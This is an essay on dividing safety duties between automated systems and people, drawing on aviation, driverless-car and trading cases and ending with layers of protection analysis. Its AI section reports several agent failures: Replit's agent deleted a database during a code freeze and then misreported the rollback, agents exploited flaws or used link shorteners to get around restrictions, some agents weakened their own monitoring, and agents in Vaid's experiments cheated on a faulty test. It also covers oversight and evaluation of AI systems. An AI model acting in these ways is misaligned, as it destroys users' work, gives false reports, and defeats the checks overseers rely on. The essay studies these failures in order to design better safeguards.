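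The rule has also been hard to put into practice. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* covers 1,176 advisories in European airspace over one year. Eight seconds after the advisory, only 38% of crews were flying at the required vertical speed by one method of assessment, and 55% by a more lenient one. The stricter method classed 34% of responses as in the wrong direction, but the lenient one only 1%. Much of this difference probably comes from aircraft that had to switch between climbing and descending, which takes a few seconds even if the pilot responds correctly. The researchers did not examine why crews failed to comply. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can now fly the manoeuvre, which removes the delay but leaves the pilots to catch any mistake by TCAS.

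### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are evidence against the rule that Überlingen might suggest, that pilots should generally defer to software. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor was wrong. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US safety board that also investigated the Uber crash, examines how Boeing had judged this risk. It relies on preliminary accident reports.

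The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added a function called MCAS to counteract this. When a sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS adjusted the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

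Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but their correction took precedence for only five seconds at a time. If the reading was still too high after that, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes or so. The crew countered each push, but only partly at the end.

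A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight and landed safely. After MCAS had moved the stabiliser several times, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor. The captain then reconnected it, found that the problem came back, and cut it off again for the rest of the flight. People could overrule MCAS, but first they had to work out what was moving the stabiliser and which switches would stop it.

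After the Lion Air crash, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, told pilots to use these switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew apparently used them, but the switches also disconnected the pilots' own electric control of the stabiliser, which was still in a position that forced the nose down. The crew had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The flight recorder shows two brief electric corrections about 32 seconds before the crash, suggesting that the crew had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

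### Boeing's assumption about pilots

Boeing had classed a mistaken activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It based this rating on the assumption, which FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would easily recognise the movement and take "immediate action" to correct it.

Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor fault, which would also have set off other warnings. In the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The crews had to find the cause among all these warnings, whereas the simulator pilots had only one thing to notice. A 2020 report by the US House transportation committee found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten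 seconds to respond to such a fault in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that a fault could cause before assuming that people will respond correctly. Its argument applies to any safeguard that depends on a person reacting. Tests of those reactions should include the confusion that the failure itself would create.

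Boeing also changed the software. The version that the FAA approved in November 2020 compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if their readings differ too much. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

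The car pulled over as a fallback, which is often sensible after a minor collision because a car that stays in its lane can block traffic or cause another crash. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to analyse the accident, found that the software pulled the car over because it had misclassified the impact as a side collision. A camera on the car still had the pedestrian's legs in view, but the software did not keep track of her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

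No one in the car could override the fallback, and the software did not wait for remote staff to assess the scene. In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software so that they would remain stopped after this kind of crash.

Cruise's conduct afterwards was a separate failure. Many of its staff knew by the next morning, when the company began meeting regulators, that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Employees played regulators a video of the accident, in some cases over a poor internet connection, but did not tell them about the dragging. An early written report to the federal road safety regulator also left it out. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, though it did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive them. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that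 it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Fixing the software failure that harmed the pedestrian would not have fixed the company's dishonest reporting, or the reverse. But the two were connected, because a regulator's power to overrule a company's software depends on the company telling it what the software has done. Every car in the fleet had the same faulty fallback, and California's regulator was one of the few outsiders that could take them all off the road. It suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, three weeks after the accident.

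### What should decide precedence?

The side with better information about the particular danger has the stronger claim to prevail. TCAS had a more recent measurement of the Boeing's position than the controller, while MCAS relied on one faulty sensor even though the aircraft had a working one on its other side. Which side has better information can change during operation. Software that detects a disagreement between its sensors can yield automatically, as the revised MCAS does. Cruise's software was harder to correct in this way because it had misclassified the crash without detecting that it might be wrong.

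Designers should also consider the time available, counting only the time people have to understand the problem. The Lion Air crew had several minutes but had to spend much of that time countering one movement after another. The Überlingen advisories came 36 seconds before the collision, which left ample time for a trained response but very little for discussion. When people have no usable time, as with the unconscious F-16 pilot, software has to act first.

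If an action cannot be undone, whoever wants to take it should need more certainty than whoever wants to wait. Suppose that dragging a trapped person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. Moving the car is then worthwhile only if the chance that somebody is underneath is less than

1/10,000, or 0.01%.

Software that has just detected a collision with an unidentified object can hardly establish with enough certainty that moving is safe, so it should keep the vehicle still and ask a person. On a railway crossing, waiting by mistake could be almost as dangerous as moving by mistake, so less certainty would be needed and it might be better to drive off at once.

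An override can also fail or do harm. The 737's cutout switches stopped MCAS, but they also took away the pilots' electric trim control. At Überlingen, the controller's instruction reached one crew by radio, but the Boeing crew's reply was lost. Waymo's cars had to wait for remote staff who could not keep up, and Citigroup's trader could dismiss 711 warnings with a click. Before letting a person overrule the software, a designer should test whether the person can use the override during the failure, and what else the override switches off.

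These conditions can conflict. For example, a pilot may see the surroundings better than the software does but have too little time to act on what they see. It then seems best to give precedence to the side whose mistakes the other can still correct. A pilot who follows a mistaken TCAS advisory can still stop the manoeuvre if they see the ground or another aircraft, but two crews who improvise may have no time to correct each other.

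### Avoiding the conflict

European authorities approved a newer collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xa/Xo, in March 2025. EUROCONTROL's April 2025 guide keeps the principle that avoiding a collision takes precedence over a controller's clearance, but it also describes ways to make conflicting instructions less likely. If two aircraft are dangerously close and neither has reported an advisory, controllers should tell them to turn rather than climb or descend. TCAS gives only vertical instructions, so a pilot can in principle follow both the advisory and the turn. If doing both at once is too much, the advisory takes priority.

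Some countries now send advisories automatically to controllers' screens, which could have alerted the controller at Überlingen. But the information can arrive several seconds late, and by then the advisory may have changed. ICAO has published no rules for using this information, and pilots still have to report advisories by radio even where the system is in place.

Airbus has tried to prevent unnecessary advisories. They often occur when an aircraft climbs quickly towards a level 1,000 feet below another aircraft. The climbing aircraft is going to level off in time, but TCAS does not account for this. A function on many newer Airbus aircraft responds to the first traffic warning by automatically slowing the climb as the aircraft approaches its assigned level. This can create a small conflict if a controller has told the crew to keep climbing at a particular rate, and the crew may then have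 to stop the software from slowing the climb.

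## What changes when the automated system is an AI agent?

TCAS can issue only a few kinds of advisory, and an order router can only send or cancel orders. An AI agent has far more options. A person gives it a goal in ordinary language and access to software tools, and the language model inside it chooses the steps, which may include writing and running new programs. Engineers cannot list those steps in advance, so they cannot set a safe limit for each one. However, an agent can read rules written for people and usually follows them. A designer can therefore make an agent unable to do something, which is the only option with a router, or tell it not to.

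### Instructions and permissions

An instruction to an agent is like a written procedure for staff. It can be broad enough to cover cases that nobody foresaw, such as "do nothing that would interrupt the service", but it protects only if the agent understands and follows it. A permission is an action that other software allows the agent to take. If the agent's database account can read records but not delete them, the database will reject every delete command, whatever the agent has decided. A withheld permission is therefore a built-in safeguard, and it resembles a guard because a separate, simpler program does the blocking.

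Even rare disobedience adds up. Suppose an agent obeys a prohibition 99.9% of the time when breaking it would help with the task, and that such an occasion arises 50 times a week. Its chance of getting through a year without a breach is

0.999²⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.07,

or about 7%. A company running a hundred such agents should expect about five breaches a week. Repetition does not wear down a withheld permission in the same way, although somebody has to set it up correctly, and the agent may find another route to the same result.

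Permissions are also cruder than instructions. An agent that is barred from deleting anything cannot clear out old test data, so a person has to do it or grant an exception. Many useful rules, such as not misleading customers, cannot become permissions because a database has no way to check whether a sentence is misleading.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which builds and runs software for customers, deleted a live application's database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. Jason Lemkin, a Replit customer who runs a community for software founders, had declared the freeze, but no access permissions enforced it.

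It then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. That was wrong, and Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the application was only a demonstration, but the deleted data was real. Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

At the time, Replit used the same database for previews, testing and the live product, so an agent experimenting in the test version could also damage the live product. Over the following weekend, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced in a post quoted by The Stack that the company was automatically separating test and live databases "to prevent this categorically". Fortune reports that Replit also improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode, in which a customer can discuss changes with the agent without risking the live code.

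These remedies mostly limit what the agent can do and do not depend on a more strongly worded rule. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the test database, and for most applications the agent can look at live data only through a read-only copy.

Even with the separation, the agent can still affect the live database indirectly, because it writes the program that the customer later publishes, and that program can change the database. A mistake in the program could delete customers' records a week later without anyone breaking a freeze. Testing and review have to catch such mistakes. Limiting the agent's permissions also could not have prevented its false statement about the rollback, but the backup worked regardless of what the agent said.

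### Can an agent handle what nobody foresaw?

The frame problem is a weaker objection to agents than to older software, because agents can interpret situations that nobody coded for. A bank's fraud detector may have no rule for a customer who is furnishing a new house. An agent could come up with that explanation and check for a recent change of address. Dietterich gave AI systems an F for improvising solutions before such agents were available.

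Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Princeton made the agents' tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, for example by refusing a login. They also changed the names and formats of the data. Most of the models performed almost as well with these changes as under normal conditions.

But the same agents had more trouble with rewording that people would hardly notice. Several models did markedly worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing the meaning (say, "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription"). So the agents fail in different situations from a conventional program, and those situations are harder to predict.

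An agent's ability to improvise can also defeat safeguards. In 2026, OpenAI's agents caused security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by exploiting previously unknown flaws to get past protections that blocked their task. A conventional program stops or reports an error when it is blocked. With an agent, having no response to an unforeseen situation is less of a worry than responding in a way people did not expect.

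### Agents as first responders

This worry was central to a 2026 dispute about repairing failed services. Engineers at software companies take turns being on call, so an alarm can wake them at night to fix an outage. Boris Tane, who founded a company to automate such work, argues that agents can now do most of it. Lorin Hochstein (2026) quotes and answers Tane's proposal in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*.

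Tane wants agents to receive every alarm first, investigate it, and repair what they can. The agents would wake a person only for "something genuinely novel", with the evidence already collected. Tane expects most teams won't do this but thinks they should.

People's poor record at monitoring automated systems supports part of the case for giving agents the job. Nobody at Knight Capital acted on the 97 e-mails about its router, but an agent assigned to monitor them could have read each one as it arrived.

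Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex systems, agrees that agents will repair many faults. He cites Ashby's Law, the principle that the more situations a control system has to handle, the more complex it must be. Only something as complex as an agent could take on such general work. But the added complexity also makes the whole system harder for people to understand, and he gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of the harm a control system can cause when it behaves unexpectedly.

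He expects an outage that the agents cannot handle but try to repair anyway. They make it worse and try again. By the time a person steps in, several failed repairs have obscured the original fault, and the agents may still be attempting more. He thinks better models will not necessarily help, because their behaviour may become more complex without becoming more human, and engineers are used to predicting what human colleagues will do.

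The agents would also need permission to change live systems without asking, which is much the same power that Replit took away from its agent.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, reports that in October the company's agents had a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce new models, and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring was one of the agents' better tasks, but a success rate does not show how they failed. An agent that fails by handing a problem to a person does far less harm than one that fails by stopping a healthy run.

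A few outages that agents make worse can cancel out the time they save on the rest. As a rough example, suppose an engineer needs an hour for an average outage, so 100 outages last 6,000 minutes. Agents resolve 79 of them in five minutes each. They spend 20 minutes on each of the other 21 before waking an engineer, who then needs the usual hour. The total falls to 2,075 minutes. But if the agents make three of those 21 outages so much worse that each lasts a full day, the total rises to 6,155 minutes, slightly more than without agents.

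The outage Hochstein describes is a prediction, and Tane could partly address it by restricting agents' permissions. A limit on repeated actions, like the one in the EU's trading rules, could stop an agent after two failed repairs, and the engineer who takes over could revoke its permission to make changes. Otherwise, Tane's plan depends on agents recognising when they can't solve a problem.

### How reliable are agents?

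Rabanser and colleagues measured this ability and several others. They argue that the usual score, the share of tasks an agent completes, leaves out most of what an engineer would want to know about a machine. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and split them into twelve measures. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

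| Dimension | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way, by similar steps and at similar cost | Low for every model in whether attempts succeed |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faulty tools, changed formats and reworded instructions | High for faults and formats, uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Better on average, but often a poor guide to which tasks failed |
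| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how badly | Far fewer breaches in the newest models |

For consistency, each agent attempted every task five times. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the task scores

(2p − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time. One always completes the same four-fifths of the tasks and always fails at the rest, so it scores a perfect 1. The other succeeds in four attempts out of five at every task and scores only 0.36. The first agent is much easier to use safely, because its owner can learn which tasks to keep away from it. The score ignores how much an agent can do, so one that fails at everything is perfectly consistent.

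Agents often failed at tasks they had completed before, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness in the models where they could. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a more capable model can attempt a task in more ways.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, and it discriminates if it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its owner cannot tell which fifth of the work to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on a customer-service test with fairly structured tasks, but not noticeably on GAIA, a test of open-ended tasks with web pages and files,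 where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

That is a problem for Tane's plan, since an unfamiliar outage is probably more like an open-ended task than a refund request. The researchers also asked the agents for their confidence only after each task, whereas an agent on call would have to detect its own uncertainty before it changed anything.

The safety score subtracts the expected harm from 1:

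1 − (chance of breaking a rule × average severity when it does).

A minor breach has a severity of 0.25 and the worst kind has 1. An agent that commits a minor breach in 10% of its tasks therefore scores 0.975, and so does one that commits the worst kind in 2.5% of them. Most organisations would strongly prefer the agent with the minor breaches. Deleting a company's database may be thousands of times worse than a minor breach, but it can count for at most four times as much. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breaches.

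Overall reliability rose only slightly over the two years, even though the models became much more accurate. It improved moderately in customer service and barely on GAIA. The evidence is narrow because the customer-service test had just 26 tasks after those with errors were removed, another language model judged the breaches, and the companies have since released newer models. Even so, an organisation probably can't replace its own tests with the accuracy figure in an announcement. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum scores that an agent must reach before it may work on live systems, with stricter ones where no person reviews the result. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be good at assisting a person but still too unreliable to replace one.

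### Can agents check one another?

If people are too slow to review everything agents do, other agents could do it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how agents respond to one another's misconduct.

Reward hacking means getting a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. An agent could submit correct code, report the error, or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. In the basic experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

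Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. When the record included a cheating submission marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

An AI reviewer that read the submitted code approved only one of 172 cheats. That compares well with the radiologists and doctors who followed an AI's wrong suggestions, although code written to satisfy a wrong test is probably easy to spot. The reviewer kept the rejected cheats out of the product, but they stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat.

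Vaid offers two explanations. First, an accepted cheat may act as permission, which would explain why agents copied the same code much more often when the record marked it as accepted. Telling agents in one sentence that code passing the visible tests is accepted had a similar effect. Of 68 agents working alone with this sentence and no example to copy, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such sentence. Second, the record may show agents a method that works, which would explain why so many copied rejected cheats. The explanations could both be true, but a clearer label helps against the first problem, while hiding the rejected code helps against the second.

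Warnings from honest agents worked better than labels. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat. That fell to 12 of 80 when a message in the team chat named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 of 80 after two such messages. A warning helped much less once the system had accepted a cheat, with 82% of agents still cheating.

People in high-reliability organisations report errors openly so that others can avoid them. That habit is harder to transfer to these agents, because describing the fault discouraged cheating but sharing the example itself spread it. A near-miss report for agents should perhaps explain what was wrong without including the code.

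Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. All 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of the agents that met an accepted cheat on their first problem also cheated on the next one in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that began with an empty record. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Starting new agents between tasks may therefore be an easy precaution.

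Results differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. But this doesn't mean that one company's models are always safer. In other research from 2026 that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. All the tasks in Vaid's experiments involved programming with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the experiments don't show how often such a chain begins in ordinary work.

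A designer cannot count a group of agents as several independent safeguards if the agents read one another's work. An agent that checks others should see only what it needs for the check, and a person or a simple program should confirm that the tests are correct.

### Cutting off the internet

Agents can also interfere with the checks on themselves. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring.

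Anthropic described milder cases that month in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its model Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world effects and were much less severe than security incidents it had reported in July and September.

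The link shorteners show how a permission can fail. The tool limited which pages Claude could fetch, and Claude used the shorteners to get around the limit. A designer could block link shorteners too, but would then have to think of the next indirect route before the agent does, so the designer of the safeguard now faces the frame problem.

Anthropic took a cruder precaution by cutting off internet access for all its evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). An agent without a connection cannot submit a form on a government website by any route, so nobody has to predict which route it would try. However, tests without the live web are less like the work that customers give their agents, and they may miss the behaviour that led Anthropic to impose the restriction.

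The organisation around the agents also mattered here, because people had to notice the actions in the records, recognise them as a problem and decide to give up a useful connection. A company that did not check the records, or did not want to know, would have left the connection open.

### Outsiders inside the laboratories

Outsiders cannot judge these habits by testing a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. For example, they depend on whether a company monitors every use of its agents and what it does when it finds something worrying. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, adds that a test just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident arose much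 earlier in development.

In October 2026 Anthropic therefore gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators can see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The six evaluators have company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive details but cannot veto their findings.

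The first results suggest that the evaluators are willing to disagree with their host. In November, METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

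*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Readers therefore cannot check much of METR's reasoning and have to trust its judgement on the missing evidence. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and without that right readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete.

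Anthropic likens its arrangement with METR to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison helps explain METR's access but overstates its power. A bank cannot refuse examiners, and their agency can order it to change its practices, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement. Funding is another difference. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

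In November, OpenAI announced its own scheme on narrower terms, with staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

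OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the scheme falls well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

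Knight Capital's collapse shows why the critics' complaint is serious. Its written assessment of its controls looked adequate, and the best evidence of trouble was in internal e-mails that nobody was assigned to read. An assessor who could see only the documents and systems Knight selected would probably have missed that evidence. The SEC obtained it afterwards because it had legal powers to investigate.

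Examiners with full access may also come to see things as their hosts do. US government auditors raised this concern about bank examiners when they criticized one of the country's main bank regulators for not requiring the managers of its supervisory teams to rotate (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*). Assessors who stay for six weeks are unlikely to become so attached to a company, but they may leave before they know whom to ask.

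## How should a designer decide where each safeguard goes?

A designer should first look for a way to remove the danger. For example, a company that lets an AI agent pay its suppliers can give the agent an account that holds only enough money for one day's payments, so that no fault in the agent can empty the company's reserves. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that backups and protection systems are among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. It is usually better to eliminate hazards or loosen the links between parts.

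For the dangers that remain, six questions help in choosing between software and people:

1. How much time is there to act?
2. Can anyone specify the danger in advance?
3. How often does it arise?
4. Can anyone undo the harm?
5. What does a false stop cost?
6. Could one fault defeat several safeguards?

Time comes first because good judgement is no help if it arrives too late.

### Time

People need time to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. The designer has to compare this with the time before the damage becomes unacceptable. For a trading firm, that is roughly the loss it can bear divided by the rate at which it is losing money. Knight Capital lost $460 million over 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. A firm that lost money at the same rate and could bear a loss of $100 million would have

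100 / 10.2 ≈ 9.8 minutes.

If the firm's staff took 30 minutes to use the kill switch, it would lose about $307 million, so the switch cannot be its only protection. Min and Borch report that staff at Tyler Capital took nearly that long to use theirs.

This average is crude because Knight's final loss depended on the prices at which it closed the positions it had taken by mistake. The positions grew much faster than the loss, by an average of $148 million a minute on the SEC's figures, enough to pass the $2 million limit on Knight's account in less than a second. Tyler's staff were not responding to losses, but at Knight's average rate of loss, even a five-minute response would cost $51 million.

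Software can also give people more time without having to recognise what has gone wrong. If it slows trading enough to keep losses below $2 million a minute, the same firm has 50 minutes to act, so a response that takes half an hour becomes useful.

The calculation should start when the fault occurs, which may be well before anyone hears an alarm. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) examines how a typical AI company might lose control of a coding agent that it uses internally. One danger is that staff would shut the agent down correctly but too late, because the warning might wait in a queue or staff might need approval after recognising the problem. The paper adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have both described monitoring that reviews an agent's work after a session ends. A colleague could therefore accept the agent's code before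 the monitor has scored it for risk.

### Specification and frequency

Software can enforce an exact rule such as "never pay the same invoice twice", but it can't enforce "never pay a dishonest supplier", because nobody can list every sign of dishonesty. Many dangers fall between these two cases. For example, software can detect that a supplier's bank details have changed, but a person may have to find out why.

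The designer should next consider how often the safeguard will have to act. Suppose a person fails to respond properly to one alarm in ten. If the alarm goes off once a year, they will fail once a decade on average, but if it goes off every day, they will fail more than 36 times a year. Frequent dangers are therefore best left to software where an exact rule exists. Otherwise, the designer should try to make the danger rarer before relying on people.

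Rare dangers are difficult for both automated safeguards and people. People get out of practice, and a program that nobody has needed for five years may have stopped working without anyone noticing. Whichever the designer chooses, somebody has to test it regularly with simulated emergencies.

### Reversibility and false stops

If people can undo the harm, they can check the work afterwards, which is cheaper and causes no delay. If the harm is irreversible, they have to check before the action. A company can often dispute a card payment, but it may never recover a bank transfer once the recipient has moved the money on. Holding a transfer for a day gives staff a day to cancel it.

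Suppose checking a held payment costs $20 in staff time and a fraud costs $20,000. On these figures alone, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above one in 1,000. But a clerk who checks 999 honest payments for every fraud will probably stop looking carefully, so the threshold should be higher than one in 1,000.

On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may stop a landing. Leveson and colleagues point out that this authority only covers stopping, which is almost always safe because carriers usually operate where there is little other traffic. A pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may avoid one danger but create another. Some pilots who did this have come too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Where stopping is safe and causes little disruption, a designer can let almost anyone do it. Elsewhere, whoever stops the system needs to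 know what is happening around it, as the withdrawals during the Flash Crash showed.

### Layers of protection analysis

The chemical and oil industries have a standard way of estimating how much several safeguards achieve together, called layers of protection analysis. Engineers estimate how often something will go wrong and multiply this by the probability of failure on demand of each layer of protection:

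accidents a year = triggering events a year × p₁ × p₂ × …

An industry and government group wrote *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which includes British guidance on the method, after a 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, where about 300 tonnes of petrol had overflowed from a tank. Under the guidance, a safeguard counts as a layer only if it can prevent the accident by itself, is independent of the other layers and of whatever started the trouble, and can be checked to confirm that it still works. An alarm alone is not a layer, because somebody also has to decide what to do and have the means to do it.

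Engineers then need a probability of failure for each layer. The figures below for people come from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The figures for automatic systems come from the fuel storage guidance and the international standards IEC 61508 and 61511, which grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL).

| Layer | Assumed chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| Person responding to an alarm | 1 in 10 typically, 1 in 100 at best |
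| Automatic protection that does not meet the safety standard | 1 in 10 at best |
| Automatic safety function, SIL 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| Automatic safety function, SIL 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Automatic safety function, SIL 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

Ordinary software therefore gets no more credit than a typical person. It may well be better, but its owner has to show this by developing and testing it to the standard. Similarly, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm and the person who answers it as a full safety system if a company wants to claim that together they reduce risk by a factor of more than ten.

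HSE's best figure for people is also hard to reach because the equipment can fail. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* calculates that the hardware alone would fail 4.5% of the time in an ordinary control system and 2.4% of the time in one with a safety rating. To keep the whole layer to one failure in ten, the person using the ordinary system could fail only about 6% of the time. Neither system could keep the layer to one failure in 100, even if the person never made a mistake.

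Suppose that a trading firm makes one bad software release a year that would ruin it if nothing stopped the trading. A software limit fails to stop it one time in 100, which assumes that the firm has built the limit to the safety standard. If the limit fails, staff also fail to stop the trading in time on one occasion in ten. The firm can then expect

1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

accidents a year, or one in a thousand years. If the limit were ordinary software with a failure rate of one in ten, the figure would be one in a hundred years.

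Whether 0.001 is low enough depends on the harm. Under the fuel storage guidance, the risk of an accident that could kill between two and ten people is broadly acceptable if the accident is expected less than once in a million years. The guidance sets no figure for financial losses, so a firm has to choose its own.

### When one fault defeats both layers

Multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid only if staff are as likely to cope when the limit has failed as at any other time. But the limit and the traders' screens may rely on the same count of the firm's shares. If that count stops updating, the limit does nothing and the screens still look normal, so staff may not notice the failure.

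Let c be the share of the limit's failures that also blind the staff. The expected number of accidents a year becomes

1 × 0.01 × (c + (1 − c) × 0.1).

The table gives the results, along with those for better-trained staff who fail only one time in 100 when they can see the problem.

| Limit's failures that also blind the staff | Accidents a year, ordinary staff | Accidents a year, better-trained staff |
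|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.0019 | 0.0011 |
| 50% | 0.0055 | 0.0051 |
| All | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If half of the failures are shared, making staff ten times as reliable reduces accidents by only 8%. Reducing the shared fraction, c, from 50% to 10% reduces accidents by 65%, even with the ordinary staff. The firm could do this by having the screens take their figures directly from the exchange, which would be worth about $360,000 a year if an accident would cost $100 million. But c is usually a guess, and a firm that has never looked for shared faults will probably guess too low.

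British inspectors are strict about such overlaps. Colin Chambers, an engineer at HSE's laboratory, explains in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (2016) that HSE gives no separate credit for an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm, or who has other demands on their time. Similarly, under the fuel storage guidance, an operator who has forgotten to stop filling a tank may not count as the person who responds to the alarm. Chambers writes that operators used to be responsible both for filling tanks and for preventing overflows. After Buncefield they kept both jobs, but companies added a last layer of protection that worked without them.

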